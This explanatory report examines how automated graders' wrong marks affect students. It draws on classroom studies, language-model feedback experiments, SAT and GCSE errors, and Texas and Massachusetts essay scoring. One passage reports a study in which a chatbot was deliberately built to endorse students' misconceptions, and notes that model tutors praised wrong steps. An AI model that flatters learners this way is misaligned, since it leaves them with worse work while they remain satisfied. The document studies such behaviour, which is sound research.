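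Students acted on 22 of the 24 false negatives (92%) but only 15 of the 67 false positives (22%). Acting on a false negative means revising something that was already right, which wastes time at best. Dey and colleagues don't report whether these revisions improved or spoiled the essays, but the Illinois students who reworded correct answers often made them worse.

A better way to judge the harm from an inflated mark is to compare missing ideas that PyrEval wrongly ticked with missing ideas that it correctly flagged. Judging by the published percentages, students worked on about 58 of the 81 missing ideas it flagged, or 72%, compared with 22% of those it ticked.

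Students acted on undeserved question marks at least as often as on deserved ones, so there is no sign that they could tell the two apart. They knew that the software made mistakes, and the chart included an estimate of how accurate each judgement was. Most students still did not doubt a tick, but the study had no comparison group without these warnings, so their effect is unknown.

The researchers also looked for an effect on a multiple-choice physics test. Students who ignored more of their false positives scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 34 students had the data needed for this analysis, enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship. Students had also learned the same physics through other activities in the unit. The result is compatible with either no effect on learning or a moderate one.

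### Earlier experiments with false feedback

Psychologists had already studied the effects of inaccurate feedback. Li and colleagues cite work by Brand and colleagues in which people matched items to a sample. Those who got inaccurate feedback on their answers were more likely to fail to learn the task, and it made no difference whether the feedback came from a person or a computer. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hirst and DiGennaro Reed in which people learned nothing from inaccurate feedback and didn't start learning straight away when it became accurate. If the same is true in real courses, correcting a faulty grader halfway through a term may not help its students immediately. But these tasks were much simpler than explaining code, and the experiments didn't separate the effects of marking right answers wrong from those of marking wrong answers right.

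Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, tested something close to an unfairly low mark. They asked people general-knowledge questions and then showed them an answer to memorise. Sometimes people who had answered correctly were shown a plausible but false answer instead of the true one. At the end, everyone had to give the factually correct answers. In one experiment, people who had first answered a question correctly did so again 69% of the time after seeing a false answer, compared with 99% after seeing the true one. In another, the figures were 87% and 95%.

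Having to memorise a false answer influences people more than a simple "wrong" mark does, so these effects may not be the same size in grading. The experiments do suggest that people who are less confident in their correct answers are most at risk. In the first experiment, people who had been more confident in a correct answer were more likely to return to it. They got 60% of these questions right at the end. The figure was 85% in the second experiment, where the screen told people immediately whether the feedback was true or false.

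Knowing that the feedback was false seems to have protected people's memory for facts. In the Illinois survey, however, noticing an unfairly low mark made no measurable difference. The two results may be compatible, because the Illinois students mostly kept their understanding of the code and lost marks by rewording their answers. A student can be sure that an answer was correct and still reword it next time to satisfy the grader.

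### Wrong feedback from language models

The Illinois grader only marked answers right or wrong, and it gave every student the same model answers. A language model can write a separate explanation for each student, which creates new kinds of error. The mark may be correct but the explanation false, or the feedback may praise a mistake and then offer useful advice. None of the studies below repeats the Illinois experiment with a language model as the grader, but several test parts of the problem.

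Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, examined feedback on individual steps in logic proofs. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, wrote the next step of a proof as a student, then responded to it as a tutor. As tutors, they accepted between 6% and 71% of the wrong steps, depending on the model. They also rejected between 13% and 91% of the steps that were valid but took a longer route than the expert solution. The model that accepted the most wrong steps rejected the fewest of these valid ones, and the model that accepted the fewest rejected the most, which is the same trade-off that a decision threshold creates.

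The written comments were often partly right and partly wrong. In one case, a tutor congratulated the student for using a rule that didn't apply, then asked whether another step might lead to the conclusion more efficiently. The question was reasonable, but a student who stopped reading at the praise would think the mistake was correct. When the researchers gave a second tutor the full solution and asked it to review the first tutor's feedback, the second tutor often repeated the error. No real students took part, so the study measures the quality of the feedback, not what students would learn from it. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

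*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) reports on a real course where the mark was reliable but the explanation might not be. In autumn 2025, 215 students submitted Python programs, and tests written by the instructor determined whether each program passed. When a program failed, some students also got a short hint from GPT-4o-mini, others got a test case (an example input with its correct output), and a third group got no AI feedback.

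Twenty-four percent of the test cases were wrong and would have made even a correct program fail, and another 10% didn't expose any problem in the student's program. Students who got these faulty test cases did considerably worse than students who got valid ones. The bad feedback may not have caused the difference, because GPT-4o-mini may have made more mistakes on programs that were especially muddled.

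The hints seem to have been better than the test cases. The odds of eventually solving the problem were about 2.3 times as high for students who got hints as for students without AI feedback, while test cases made no significant difference overall. GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of a sample of hints as helpful and 2% as incorrect. These ratings may be too favorable, since models that check other models' work tend to approve too much of it.

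Only one of these recent experiments randomly assigned learners to different amounts of wrong feedback and measured what they learned. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 people twelve maths problems. One group got accurate feedback written by a language model, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback that always contained errors, and one got none. Learners whose feedback was always accurate improved significantly more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors. The researchers report no such gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

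Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and so thought harder about the problems. That group did spend more time on the problems and report more confusion. An explanation with one error can also be mostly correct, so the learners may have benefited from the rest. If feedback is wrong only some of the time, students have more reason to trust it and may check it less. But with about 63 people in each group, the difference between the half-wrong and always-wrong groups could be due to chance. The learners saw the same questions before and after the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that they could solve new ones.

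Errors that students don't expect can be very hard to notice. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook and a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). People who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made none.

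Some of that gap may come from people applying a false fact to the problem in front of them. But the researchers also found that undetected errors harmed learning and people's confidence in their own ability. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell further for women and for people who knew little about statistics.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on something closer to an inflated mark. Twenty-four students new to machine learning tried to improve two faulty models, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the student's mistaken beliefs and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, followed bad advice more often and ended up with worse models. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally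 helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately made one chatbot agree with mistakes, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots do this. But it suggests that students' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether feedback is inflated.

### Helping students notice wrong marks

The simplest remedy is to warn students that the software makes mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a test of such a warning with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising algebra. Some students read that the cartoon fox giving them hints and feedback could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages.

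The warned students asked for more hints than the unwarned students (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but they made about as many errors and took about as long. It isn't clear that they became more critical, since they asked for more help from the source they had been warned about. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't test whether the warning helped students catch one. Many students missed the final test because classes were cancelled, and the researchers don't report what anyone learned.

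Students can't tell from a general warning which feedback is wrong. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers think that expressions of uncertainty have to be more credible, and that students who stop relying on a chatbot need some other way to stay engaged. They also tried shortening the chatbot's answers, which helped learners detect logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other sources more.

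Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that grading software give more detail when it marks an answer right. It could list each requirement and the words that satisfied it, for example that "list x" specified the input. If the software gave credit for something the student hadn't written, the mistake would be easier to see. For answers marked wrong, they suggest a checklist on which students who disagree explain how their answer meets each requirement. Students would then do on their own some of what the interviewees did with a researcher. These studies haven't directly tested either idea, and the first depends on the software accurately identifying why it gave the mark. A fluent but false explanation could make an inflated mark even more convincing.

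The researchers also consider offering extra credit to students who catch inflated marks. The statistics experiment suggests that a small bonus won't be enough, although it had no comparison group without one. And if students had to double-check every "right" mark, they would spend much of their time on material they already knew. The researchers therefore prefer to target students who are more confident than their work justifies.

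Instructors could also target very hard questions with a prompt to reread the model answers after a "right" mark. Undeserved "right" marks are common on these questions, so rereading would be worth most students' time. They are rare on easy questions, where rereading would be worth almost nobody's time.

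## What else do unfairly low and inflated scores cost students?

Students can also lose grades, time and opportunities because of wrong marks. An unfairly low score mostly harms the student who receives it. An inflated score may help the student, at least for a while, but some of the harm it does falls on other people. Researchers have directly measured few of the harms of inflated scores, so more of the case against them rests on argument or on studies of human graders.

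### Lost marks and what depends on them

The loss from a single question is usually small. The Illinois exam that Azad and colleagues studied had 24 questions and counted for 10% of the final grade. If the questions carried equal weight, a student unfairly denied credit for the one question under study would lose about 0.4% of the course grade. That matters only to a student very close to a grade boundary.

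Many students are close to a grade boundary. Students in England need a grade 4 or above in their GCSEs, the exams they take at about 16, for much of the further study, training and skilled work they might go on to. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), a quarter of the GCSE grades that schools challenged in summer 2025 were 3s, more than any other grade. People mark these exams, but a computer's error at the same boundary would have the same consequences.

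A scoring failure on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had larger effects. Scanners misread some answer sheets from the October 2005 test because of humidity and faint pencil marks. Of 495,000 students, 4,411 got scores that were too low, according to The Vindicator's *SAT SCORING ERRORS Board takes hits for way officials handled mess*. Errors were as large as 450 points out of 2,400, though most were 100 or less. Duquesne University had rejected one of these students but offered her a place and a scholarship after the correction, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Colleges adjust to SAT errors* (2006) reports. Because the fault was in the scanning, the case shows how wrong scores affect students but not how often software misgrades written answers.

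Some of the best evidence on the value of a bare pass comes from *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026), a study of high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. The researchers measured how readily each teacher passed students who might otherwise have failed. When students' maths and English teachers were one standard deviation more lenient on this measure, a typical difference between teachers, their chance of being held back a year was 1.2 percentage points lower in Los Angeles and 0.4 points lower in Maryland. Their chance of graduating was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher.

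A grader that wrongly fails students presumably has the opposite effect, since students must retake a failed class to earn credit. Denning and colleagues also cite Landaud and colleagues, who found that students whose grade averages were higher by chance benefited in the long term.

Schools can also use scores to decide who needs remedial classes, so an unfairly low score could make a student spend months on familiar material. This is plausible, but none of these studies measures this effect or counts the students wrongly placed in remedial classes because of an automated grader's score.

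### How students saw the Illinois grader's errors

Students in the Illinois course greatly overestimated how often the grader rejected correct answers. Hsu and colleagues analysed the views of 70 of the roughly 600 students in spring 2020, 49 from a survey and 21 from interviews. (A 22nd interviewee didn't complete the questionnaire.) The students estimated the grader's accuracy in four ways, thinking mainly of homework:

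| | Students' average estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the grader marks wrong | 48% | 10% |
| Wrong answers that the grader marks right | 17% | 15% |
| "Wrong" marks that are deserved | 55% | 94% |
| "Right" marks that are deserved | 85% | 76% |

Students' average estimate of the rate of inflated marks was close to the true rate, though they had given such marks little thought. Fifteen participants put the rate at zero, and 19 of the 22 interviewees said they had never considered that a mark could be inflated. Nine in ten participants thought unfairly low marks were the more common error, but at the grader's actual error rates, inflated marks outnumber unfairly low ones by almost three to one when 35% of answers are correct.

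For each additional 10 percentage points in students' estimates of how often marks were unfairly low, their odds of considering the grading fair were about 30% lower, and their odds of being satisfied with its use on exams were about 34% lower. The estimates were not significantly related to satisfaction with its use on homework.

The interviews suggest that this difference arose because exam questions, unlike homework questions, allowed only one attempt and gave no partial credit. Six interviewees said that unfairly low marks on exams had frustrated, annoyed or stressed them, while five said that such marks on homework had affected them little. The statistical evidence for a difference is weaker, because the homework and exam estimates were in the same direction and the gap between them could be due to chance.

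It also isn't clear which caused which, because students who were already unhappy with the grader may have given higher estimates. Hsu and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They tested 32 relationships and chose a standard that allows about one in five significant results to be false. Women made up 70% of the volunteers, compared with 46% of the course.

Hsu and colleagues offer three explanations for the overestimate, which could all be true at once:

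- Students may notice or remember errors that hurt them more than other errors. This would be a case of algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon a program after seeing it err, even when it errs less than people do.
- Complaints circulate. Students with bad experiences were probably the likeliest to post on the course forum, and seven interviewees had often heard about unfairly low marks from others.
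- Students may be unable to tell a deserved "wrong" mark from an undeserved one, so they count both as errors.

Students' inability to tell correct grading from incorrect grading has the most direct support. On the earlier Illinois exam, 69 students appealed after the grader marked their answers wrong, and only four of them were right. Azad and colleagues found no correlation between how accurate students considered the grader and whether it had misgraded them. Students did tend to rate the grading as slightly more accurate for the kinds of question they had done well on, whether or not people had programmed exact rules for grading those questions.

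If students do mistake deserved "wrong" marks for errors, a more accurate grader may not raise their confidence much. About 6% of the Illinois grader's "wrong" marks were unfair, so halving the false negative rate would remove only about 3% of all "wrong" marks.

Students also worried about fairness to others. Thirteen of the 22 interviewees objected when the interviewer told them that classmates had got credit they hadn't earned. Across the survey and interviews, 18 people worried that the grader put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage, though the study has no data on whether it did. Nine interviewees said they would accept the same grader and policies if they took the course again, and six said they would not. Three others would accept the grader only for homework, and another three only if it improved.

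These attitudes date from before ChatGPT, and Orgill (2026) suggests that they may be changing as students get used to AI in class. Yet in a pilot of an AI grading platform with 19 schoolteachers, students were still sceptical of grading by AI alone, though they liked the immediate feedback (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*).

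### Appealing, and writing for the machine

Students can recover lost marks by appealing, but this takes effort. Six of the interviewees in Hsu and colleagues' study said that appeals could eventually correct errors but that the errors still frustrated and inconvenienced them. Others doubted themselves and didn't appeal. Much of this effort and worry was unnecessary, because the staff had an unannounced policy of re-marking every exam answer that the grader had rejected, whether or not the student appealed. The study didn't measure how much time students spent on appeals.

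Students also changed their writing to suit the grader. Thirteen interviewees learned to imitate the model answers and look for patterns in what earned credit. Half thought the grader rewarded technical terms, such as "concatenate" instead of "combine words". Four tried to memorise model answers or keywords. One wrote long answers to include as many keywords as possible. This probably lowered the student's score, because some words counted against an answer and longer answers usually scored lower.

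Some of this work was useful, since learning the technical terms is part of a programming course, and nine interviewees said they had learned to turn common code patterns into plain English. But some students who felt they already understood the code resented the extra work, and one called it "a guessing game". It is unknown whether their explanations became worse as a result.

The incentive to write for the machine is easier to see with essays. Les Perelman, a retired writing professor, got a perfect score from an older essay grader for nonsense that included the sentence "In today's society, college is ambiguous", according to The Hechinger Report. Current language models may be less likely to give such obvious nonsense a high score. But the models in the OpRaise study gave somewhat higher marks to essays with a wider vocabulary and more linking words, which human markers hardly rewarded.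 Students who discovered this would have a reason to use more varied words and add linking words.

### Problems that an inflated score hides

A student whose work looks fine because of an inflated score is unlikely to get extra help. Inflated scores can also mislead a teacher who uses them to plan the next lesson. In the first drafts of the science essays that Dey and colleagues checked, 41% of the key ideas were missing, but the software reported only 29%. A teacher who relied on that class-wide figure would think the students understood the physics better than their essays showed.

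The figure would have been even less accurate if false negatives hadn't offset some of the false positives. The individual charts would be less reliable than the class-wide figure, because undeserved ticks and undeserved question marks usually go to different students and so don't cancel out. Dey and colleagues didn't study teachers' decisions, so the claim that such errors lead to worse lessons or missed help is an inference rather than a finding.

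Students whose grades overstate what they know may also struggle in the next course. The evidence for this comes from studies of lenient human teachers. Denning and colleagues measured leniency as how far a teacher's average grades exceeded what the students' test scores and other characteristics would predict. Having maths and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient lowered students' test scores the next year by about 0.02 standard deviations. It also reduced their chance of graduating from high school by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 points in Maryland. Denning and colleagues also cite a study by Insler and colleagues at the US Naval Academy, where students were assigned to instructors at random. Instructors who gave higher grades tended to harm students' performance in follow-on courses.

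The effect on each student is small. Piedmont Exedra's *There are 2 types of grade inflation* (2026) reports that students of more lenient teachers earned $56 less one year after high school and $145 less after six years. Denning and colleagues estimate that one year's students of such a teacher together lose $213,872 in lifetime earnings, in present-day value. That is $2,100 to $2,400 for each of the 90 to 100 students a teacher typically has.

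An automated grader's errors might do less harm than this, or a different kind of harm. Students often know that a teacher is lenient and may study less as a result, but an occasional, unexpected inflated mark gives them no reason to do so. A grader that is lenient with everyone is more like the lenient teachers in the study, especially if students find out.

Inflation at the pass mark had different effects, and it can do more good than harm for a student on the edge of failing. Teachers who were more willing to pass struggling students didn't lower later test scores, and the gains in graduation were mostly among students with low grades. But fewer of these teachers' students enrolled in or completed bachelor's degrees, while more enrolled in shorter associate's programmes.

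### Grades that tell others less

Colleges and employers use grades to judge people they don't know. If a grader passes some students who should have failed, a pass becomes weaker evidence of ability and is worth less to the students who earned it. Unfairly low scores similarly make a fail weaker evidence that a student lacks ability. The size of this harm is hard to estimate. The Vindicator reports that some admissions officers valued the SAT partly because high-school grade inflation had made applicants harder to tell apart, so the scoring errors exasperated them.

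Where places are limited, an inflated score can cost another student directly. Suppose that five people apply for three scholarships, which go to the highest scores, and the grader gives Dev five points too many:

| Applicant | Deserved score | Score received | Deserves a scholarship | Gets a scholarship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 84 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 81 | 81 | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | 78 | 78 | Yes | **No** |
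| Dev | 75 | **80** | No | **Yes** |
| Ella | 70 | 70 | No | No |

Chloe loses her scholarship even though the grader scored her work correctly. An unfairly low score can do as much damage. If the grader had instead given Ben 73 and everyone else the scores they deserved, Ben would have lost his scholarship to Dev. But Ben could ask for a re-mark and get his points back, while a re-mark wouldn't change Chloe's score.

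A grading error displaces another student only if students compete for limited places and the errors are uneven. If all five applicants got five extra points, the same three would win. And if everyone with at least 80 points got a scholarship, the error in Dev's score would take nothing from Chloe, who wouldn't have qualified anyway.

The SAT errors gave more than 600 students scores that were too high and led to a class action. Inside Higher Ed reports that the suit sought to represent students with unfairly low scores and also those with accurate scores who had competed against students with inflated ones. Including the second group widened the potential class from a few thousand people to a few hundred thousand.

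The number who lost something must have been far smaller. Each student with an inflated score could take up only one college place, so even if every inflated score had been decisive, these students would have directly displaced at most about 600 applicants. Some of those applicants might then have taken other people's places elsewhere, and lost scholarships would add to the total. Nobody could easily identify the applicants who lost out, because that would require knowing how each college would have decided with the right scores.

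### Why inflated scores are harder to see

Students have a reason to complain about a score that is too low, but not about one that is too high. In 1925–26, Miller tested how much this matters in *An Experimental Test of Intellectual Honesty* by returning test papers to two university classes with deliberate errors in some of the total scores. He put the answers on the blackboard and asked the students to check their marks. They corrected 25 of the 37 scores he had lowered but only 8 of the 36 he had raised.

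Miller assumed that students noticed both kinds of error equally often, so he attributed the difference to dishonesty. But some students may have stopped checking when they saw a good score. Li and colleagues found something similar in the Illinois course, where students spent less time on feedback after an inflated mark. The two classes also differed widely, with one correcting 1 of 23 raised scores and the other 7 of 13.

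The SAT errors were discovered only after two students challenged low scores, according to Tes' *Heavy rain blamed for historic marking errors*. The company that scored the test had missed the fault in its internal checks. Its investigation also found the inflated scores, but the College Board, which runs the SAT, decided not to report the lower scores to universities. Its policy was not to punish students for technical errors, Arvidson reports.

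England's exam reviews are just as one-sided. According to Ofqual, schools challenged 243,150 GCSE grades in summer 2025, of which about 58,500 went up and 230 went down. Markers give too much credit more often than these figures suggest, since reviewers lowered 30% of the individual paper marks that they changed. Overall grades rarely fell, probably because schools mostly ask for reviews when a student has just missed a higher grade, so a few extra marks will raise the grade but losing a few won't lower it. Students who only just got their grade have good reason not to ask for a review, because losing a few marks could lower it.

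The pattern reversed when exam boards checked the grades themselves. In 2021, when exams were cancelled and teachers set grades instead, the boards' reviews changed 195 GCSE and A-level grades, lowering 179 of them, according to Booth's *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews*. The comparison isn't exact, since teachers may be more generous to their own students than examiners are to strangers.

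A developer who relies on complaints to improve a grader may therefore make it more lenient. When introducing the grader, the Illinois instructor asked students to report correct answers that it had rejected, so that the team could use them as examples. Such reports reveal few new kinds of wrong answer. The Illinois staff could still measure inflated marks because they also checked exam answers that the grader had accepted, though they never took away the undeserved points.

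## What happened when computer-graded state exams were challenged?

Texas and Massachusetts both use software to score essays on state tests, and schools in both states have had scores corrected after questioning them. In Texas, human scorers raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026 after a second reading. In Massachusetts, one teacher's doubts in 2025 led the state to correct the scores of about 1,400 essays. Most of the errors found were unfairly low scores.

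### How Texas scores written answers

Texas redesigned its STAAR tests (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness) in 2023 and now requires six to seven times as many written answers. It began scoring them with software that December. To build the system, the state gathered 3,000 responses that people had scored twice, The Texas Tribune reported in 2024. The software learned which features of an answer's writing and meaning go with each score. State officials say it isn't generative AI like ChatGPT and doesn't learn from one answer to the next.

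The software scores every answer on the English-language tests first. People then score at least a quarter of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). In spring 2024, people scored a random tenth of all answers, plus those with unusual features and those where the software reported the lowest confidence that its score would match a human's. The human scorers don't see the computer's score, and their score is final. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.

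The software gives some answers a zero with no human check. These include refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays copied mostly from the reading passage. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and about 16% of third-graders' essays got a zero this way.

### The rise in zeros

Zeros on the writing questions spiked in December 2023, when computers first scored the exams. Menchaca (2026) notes in *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* that the state pointed out many of the students were retaking the test. The state also blamed the new rubric. It told NBC DFW that any real attempt at an answer earned more than zero under the old rubric, but now even a grammatically perfect essay gets zero if it is off topic. An essay that scores zero for its ideas automatically scores zero for its grammar and spelling.

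These explanations didn't satisfy everyone. In June 2024 the superintendent of Dallas's schools said that 45% to 50% of the district's students had scored zero on the spring essays, according to a Voice Media Group news story. School leaders in Dallas and Fort Worth argued that their students were making good progress on other standardised tests. Those results are weak evidence against the software, since the other tests may not have included an essay.

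People also scored a random tenth of the answers, which allows a better test. In spring 2024, averaged across the grades, people gave 29% of these essays a zero for ideas, and the software gave 25%. The software gave fewer zeros than people in every grade. The rubric and the students' writing therefore probably explain most of that spring's zeros. But the comparison leaves out the essays that the software zeroed without a human check, and it doesn't cover the December 2023 exams that first caused alarm.

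### What the rescoring figures show

A district can ask for a person to rescore a student's answer, either on its own account or for a parent. Menchaca reports the number of requests for the reading tests and says that the number of corrections doubled in 2026, which implies the approximate figure for 2025 here:

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Raised scores per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
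| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | About 6,650 | About 31 |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21 |

Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks requests rose because superintendents and the media spread the word that rescoring was possible. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees the rise as a sign that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), a summary of the Tribune's reporting. The falling success rate fits Matney's explanation better, because districts that have just learned about rescoring may send more doubtful cases. If districts had been reacting to worse scoring, one would expect their requests to succeed at least as often as before.

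Districts choose to challenge the answers with the most to gain, so the 2026 figures don't mean that one in five of all answers was scored too low. Arlington's school district, for example, gave priority to papers closest to a higher performance level, according to a Citizen Portal summary of a board meeting.

Even if the essays had been chosen at random, rescoring might have raised a similar share of scores. In the 2024 random sample, the software's score for ideas differed from the human score on 41% to 51% of essays, depending on the grade level, usually by one point on a scale of 0 to 6. The average scores were nearly equal, so the human score was probably higher on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the essays and lower on about as many. These figures are only a rough guide to rescoring results, because districts also send short answers, on which the software and people agree more often.

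Texas schools had similar results years before the state adopted automated scoring. The Lewisville district questioned zeros on high-school English tests, and 20% of the answers it sent for review came back with a higher grade, according to the Texas Observer. FOX 7 Austin's *Lewisville ISD finds flaws in STAAR tests scoring* puts the figure at 25%. The district had picked out suspicious scores, as districts do now, so a success rate of 20% or 25% is not unique to computer scoring.

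The computer had originally assigned 58% of the scores that were raised in 2026, and people had assigned 42%, although people score only about a quarter of all answers. If people scored 28% of answers in 2026, as in 2024, their scores were nearly twice as likely to be raised as the computer's (0.42 / 0.28 = 1.5, compared with 0.58 / 0.72 = 0.8). At first sight, this suggests that the human scorers made errors more often.

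But human scorers get the hardest answers. On the short answers that the software was unsure about in 2024, two human scorers agreed only 79% of the time, compared with 85% in the random sample. The software matched the human score on 73% of the uncertain answers, compared with 87% in the random sample. Many of the uncertain answers are also borderline between two scores, so a second reader can easily choose the other one. The human scorers may therefore have had more scores raised because of the answers they were given.

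The comparison also depends on what share of the requests were about human-scored answers. If 42% were, human and computer scores were equally likely to go up on review. If only 28% were, human scores were nearly twice as likely to go up. Neither figure would show how often people or the computer gave too much credit.

Fewer than 0.5% of the written answers on the 2026 reading tests had their scores changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of the Tribune's story. This is weak evidence of the error rate, because most answers were never rechecked. Even if every request was for a different student, districts questioned the scores of only about 2% of the roughly 3.2 million students who took the tests.

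### The 27,200 students in September

A month before the rescoring figures came out, the state announced that about 27,200 students had gained credit on the 2026 reading tests. Menchaca explains in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) that these corrections were separate from the rescoring. They came from an annual state review and concerned questions that ask for only a number, a word or a short phrase. The automated scoring engine doesn't score these questions, so adding the 27,200 to the 13,300 would greatly exaggerate the number of corrections to longer written answers.

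The state's spokesperson gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" instead of "first". The original scoring rules might reject that answer, but a subject expert might accept it. If a program applied those rules, as seems likely, an automated grader was still giving unfairly low scores, though it was much simpler than the engine that scores essays.

The state's own review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7% of them. The state promised not to lower any scores, according to *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), a Tribune story reprinted by The Gilmer Mirror. The review therefore corrected only scores that were too low.

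### Who pays for a second reading?

A district pays $50 for each test it sends for rescoring if the score stays the same, and nothing if the score changes. Bot Mutiny reports that the state also rescored essays automatically, for free, when a student was one point below the next performance level, so one district chose to send in the tests of students who were two points below.

The state waives the fee if the score "changes", but it's unclear from its description of the process whether a score can go down. The published results list only increases. A district risks only the fee if scores can't fall, and even if they can, it has little to lose by choosing students just below a boundary, as schools in England do.

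In 2026 Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and scores rose on 34% of them. If the other scores stayed the same, the district owed about $168,000, or a little under $100 for each score raised. A district with the statewide success rate of about 21% would pay roughly $190 for each. Dallas may have a higher rate because it is better at choosing which tests to challenge, and that takes staff who have time to read the essays.

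Of about 1,200 districts and charter networks in the state, more than 250 made requests in 2026, and nearly 90% of those had at least one score raised. Some of the others chose not to make requests. North East ISD in San Antonio, for example, reviewed its students' scores and decided that requests wouldn't help its scores or ratings. The fee or the work may deter small or poor districts, but the reported figures don't break requests down by district wealth, so they can't show how often this happens.

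### What changed for students and schools

A corrected score can decide whether a student passes. High-school students in Texas need to pass English tests to graduate, and younger students with low scores may have to do extra tutoring. The new scores arrive weeks after school ends. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that, until then, some students believe they have failed and may have to take a remedial class or miss athletics.

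The scores also matter to schools, because the state grades every school and district from A to F, largely on test results. If one school gets failing grades five years in a row, the state can take over the whole district and replace its elected board. Dallas estimated that the automatic and requested rescores together raised five of its schools by a letter grade in 2026, one from D to C and four from C to B. The separate September review raised the grades of nine schools and five districts. One of those districts, Southwest ISD, went from 79 to 80 points, just enough for a B.

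The Arlington school district sent in more than 4,000 tests for rescoring. The contractor's website showed the files as processed, but the contractor later said they had never reached the rescoring queue. Five schools then received lower ratings than they deserved, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In the results that had come back by early August, scores had gone up on 25% of the tests from grades 3 to 8 and 16% of the high-school tests. After the district appealed, six schools gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points, CBS News reports in *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

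Correcting only the scores that are too low can make a school's rating less accurate, even though each correction is deserved. Suppose a school has 100 essays, of which 20 scored a point too low and 20 a point too high. The errors cancel, so the school's average is right. If the school gets ten of the low scores corrected, ten students have fairer scores, but the average is now 0.1 points too high. A neighbouring school that has the same errors but requests no corrections keeps an accurate average and looks slightly worse by comparison. But if the grader scores every essay too low, corrections bring the average closer to the correct value.

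### The Massachusetts error

In Massachusetts, a fault affected a particular batch of essays. It came to light in the summer of 2025, after the state sent schools preliminary results from its Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) tests. NBC10 Boston reported that a third-grade teacher in Lowell was reading her students' essays when she noticed that some of the scores made no sense. She told her principal, who alerted the district.

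An assistant superintendent then read about 1,000 of Lowell's essays. One that deserved six points out of seven had received zero. Others seemed to have lost a point because the student hadn't put quotation marks around words from the reading passage. She couldn't find a pattern that explained all the errors.

Lowell reported the problem to the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, found that about 1,400 essays had the wrong scores. The state blamed a temporary technical problem. It had the essays rescored, told the 145 districts with at least one affected essay, and corrected the results in August.

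As in Texas, the software learned from essays that people had scored. People also read 10% of the essays it scored, which should have included about 140 of those with faulty scores if the faulty scores were spread evenly. Either that check missed the fault or it came too late to keep the scores out of the preliminary results.

In both states, educators who knew the students' work found errors that the routine checks had missed. Once Massachusetts knew about the fault, the contractor could look for every essay it had affected, so one teacher's complaint helped students in 145 districts, most of which had probably noticed nothing. Texas, by contrast, has treated each error as a disagreement about a single answer. Apart from the automatic rescores near a boundary, a student's essay gets a second reading only if the district asks for one, even if a nearly identical essay elsewhere had its score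 raised.

A search for a known fault can also turn up inflated scores, as happened with the SAT. But all the examples from Lowell involved lost credit, and the reported total of 1,400 doesn't separate scores that were too low from any that were too high. In Texas, inflated scores stay hidden because no district pays $50 to have a good score checked. The state's random sample must contain many inflated scores, since the software's scores differed from people's in both directions, but students in that sample receive the human score.

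### Is automated scoring worth it?

The Texas agency defends computer scoring mainly on practical grounds. Its spokesperson told the Tribune that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. Without computer scoring, the exams might have fewer written questions, and the state's director of student assessment said the state wanted to keep as many as it could.

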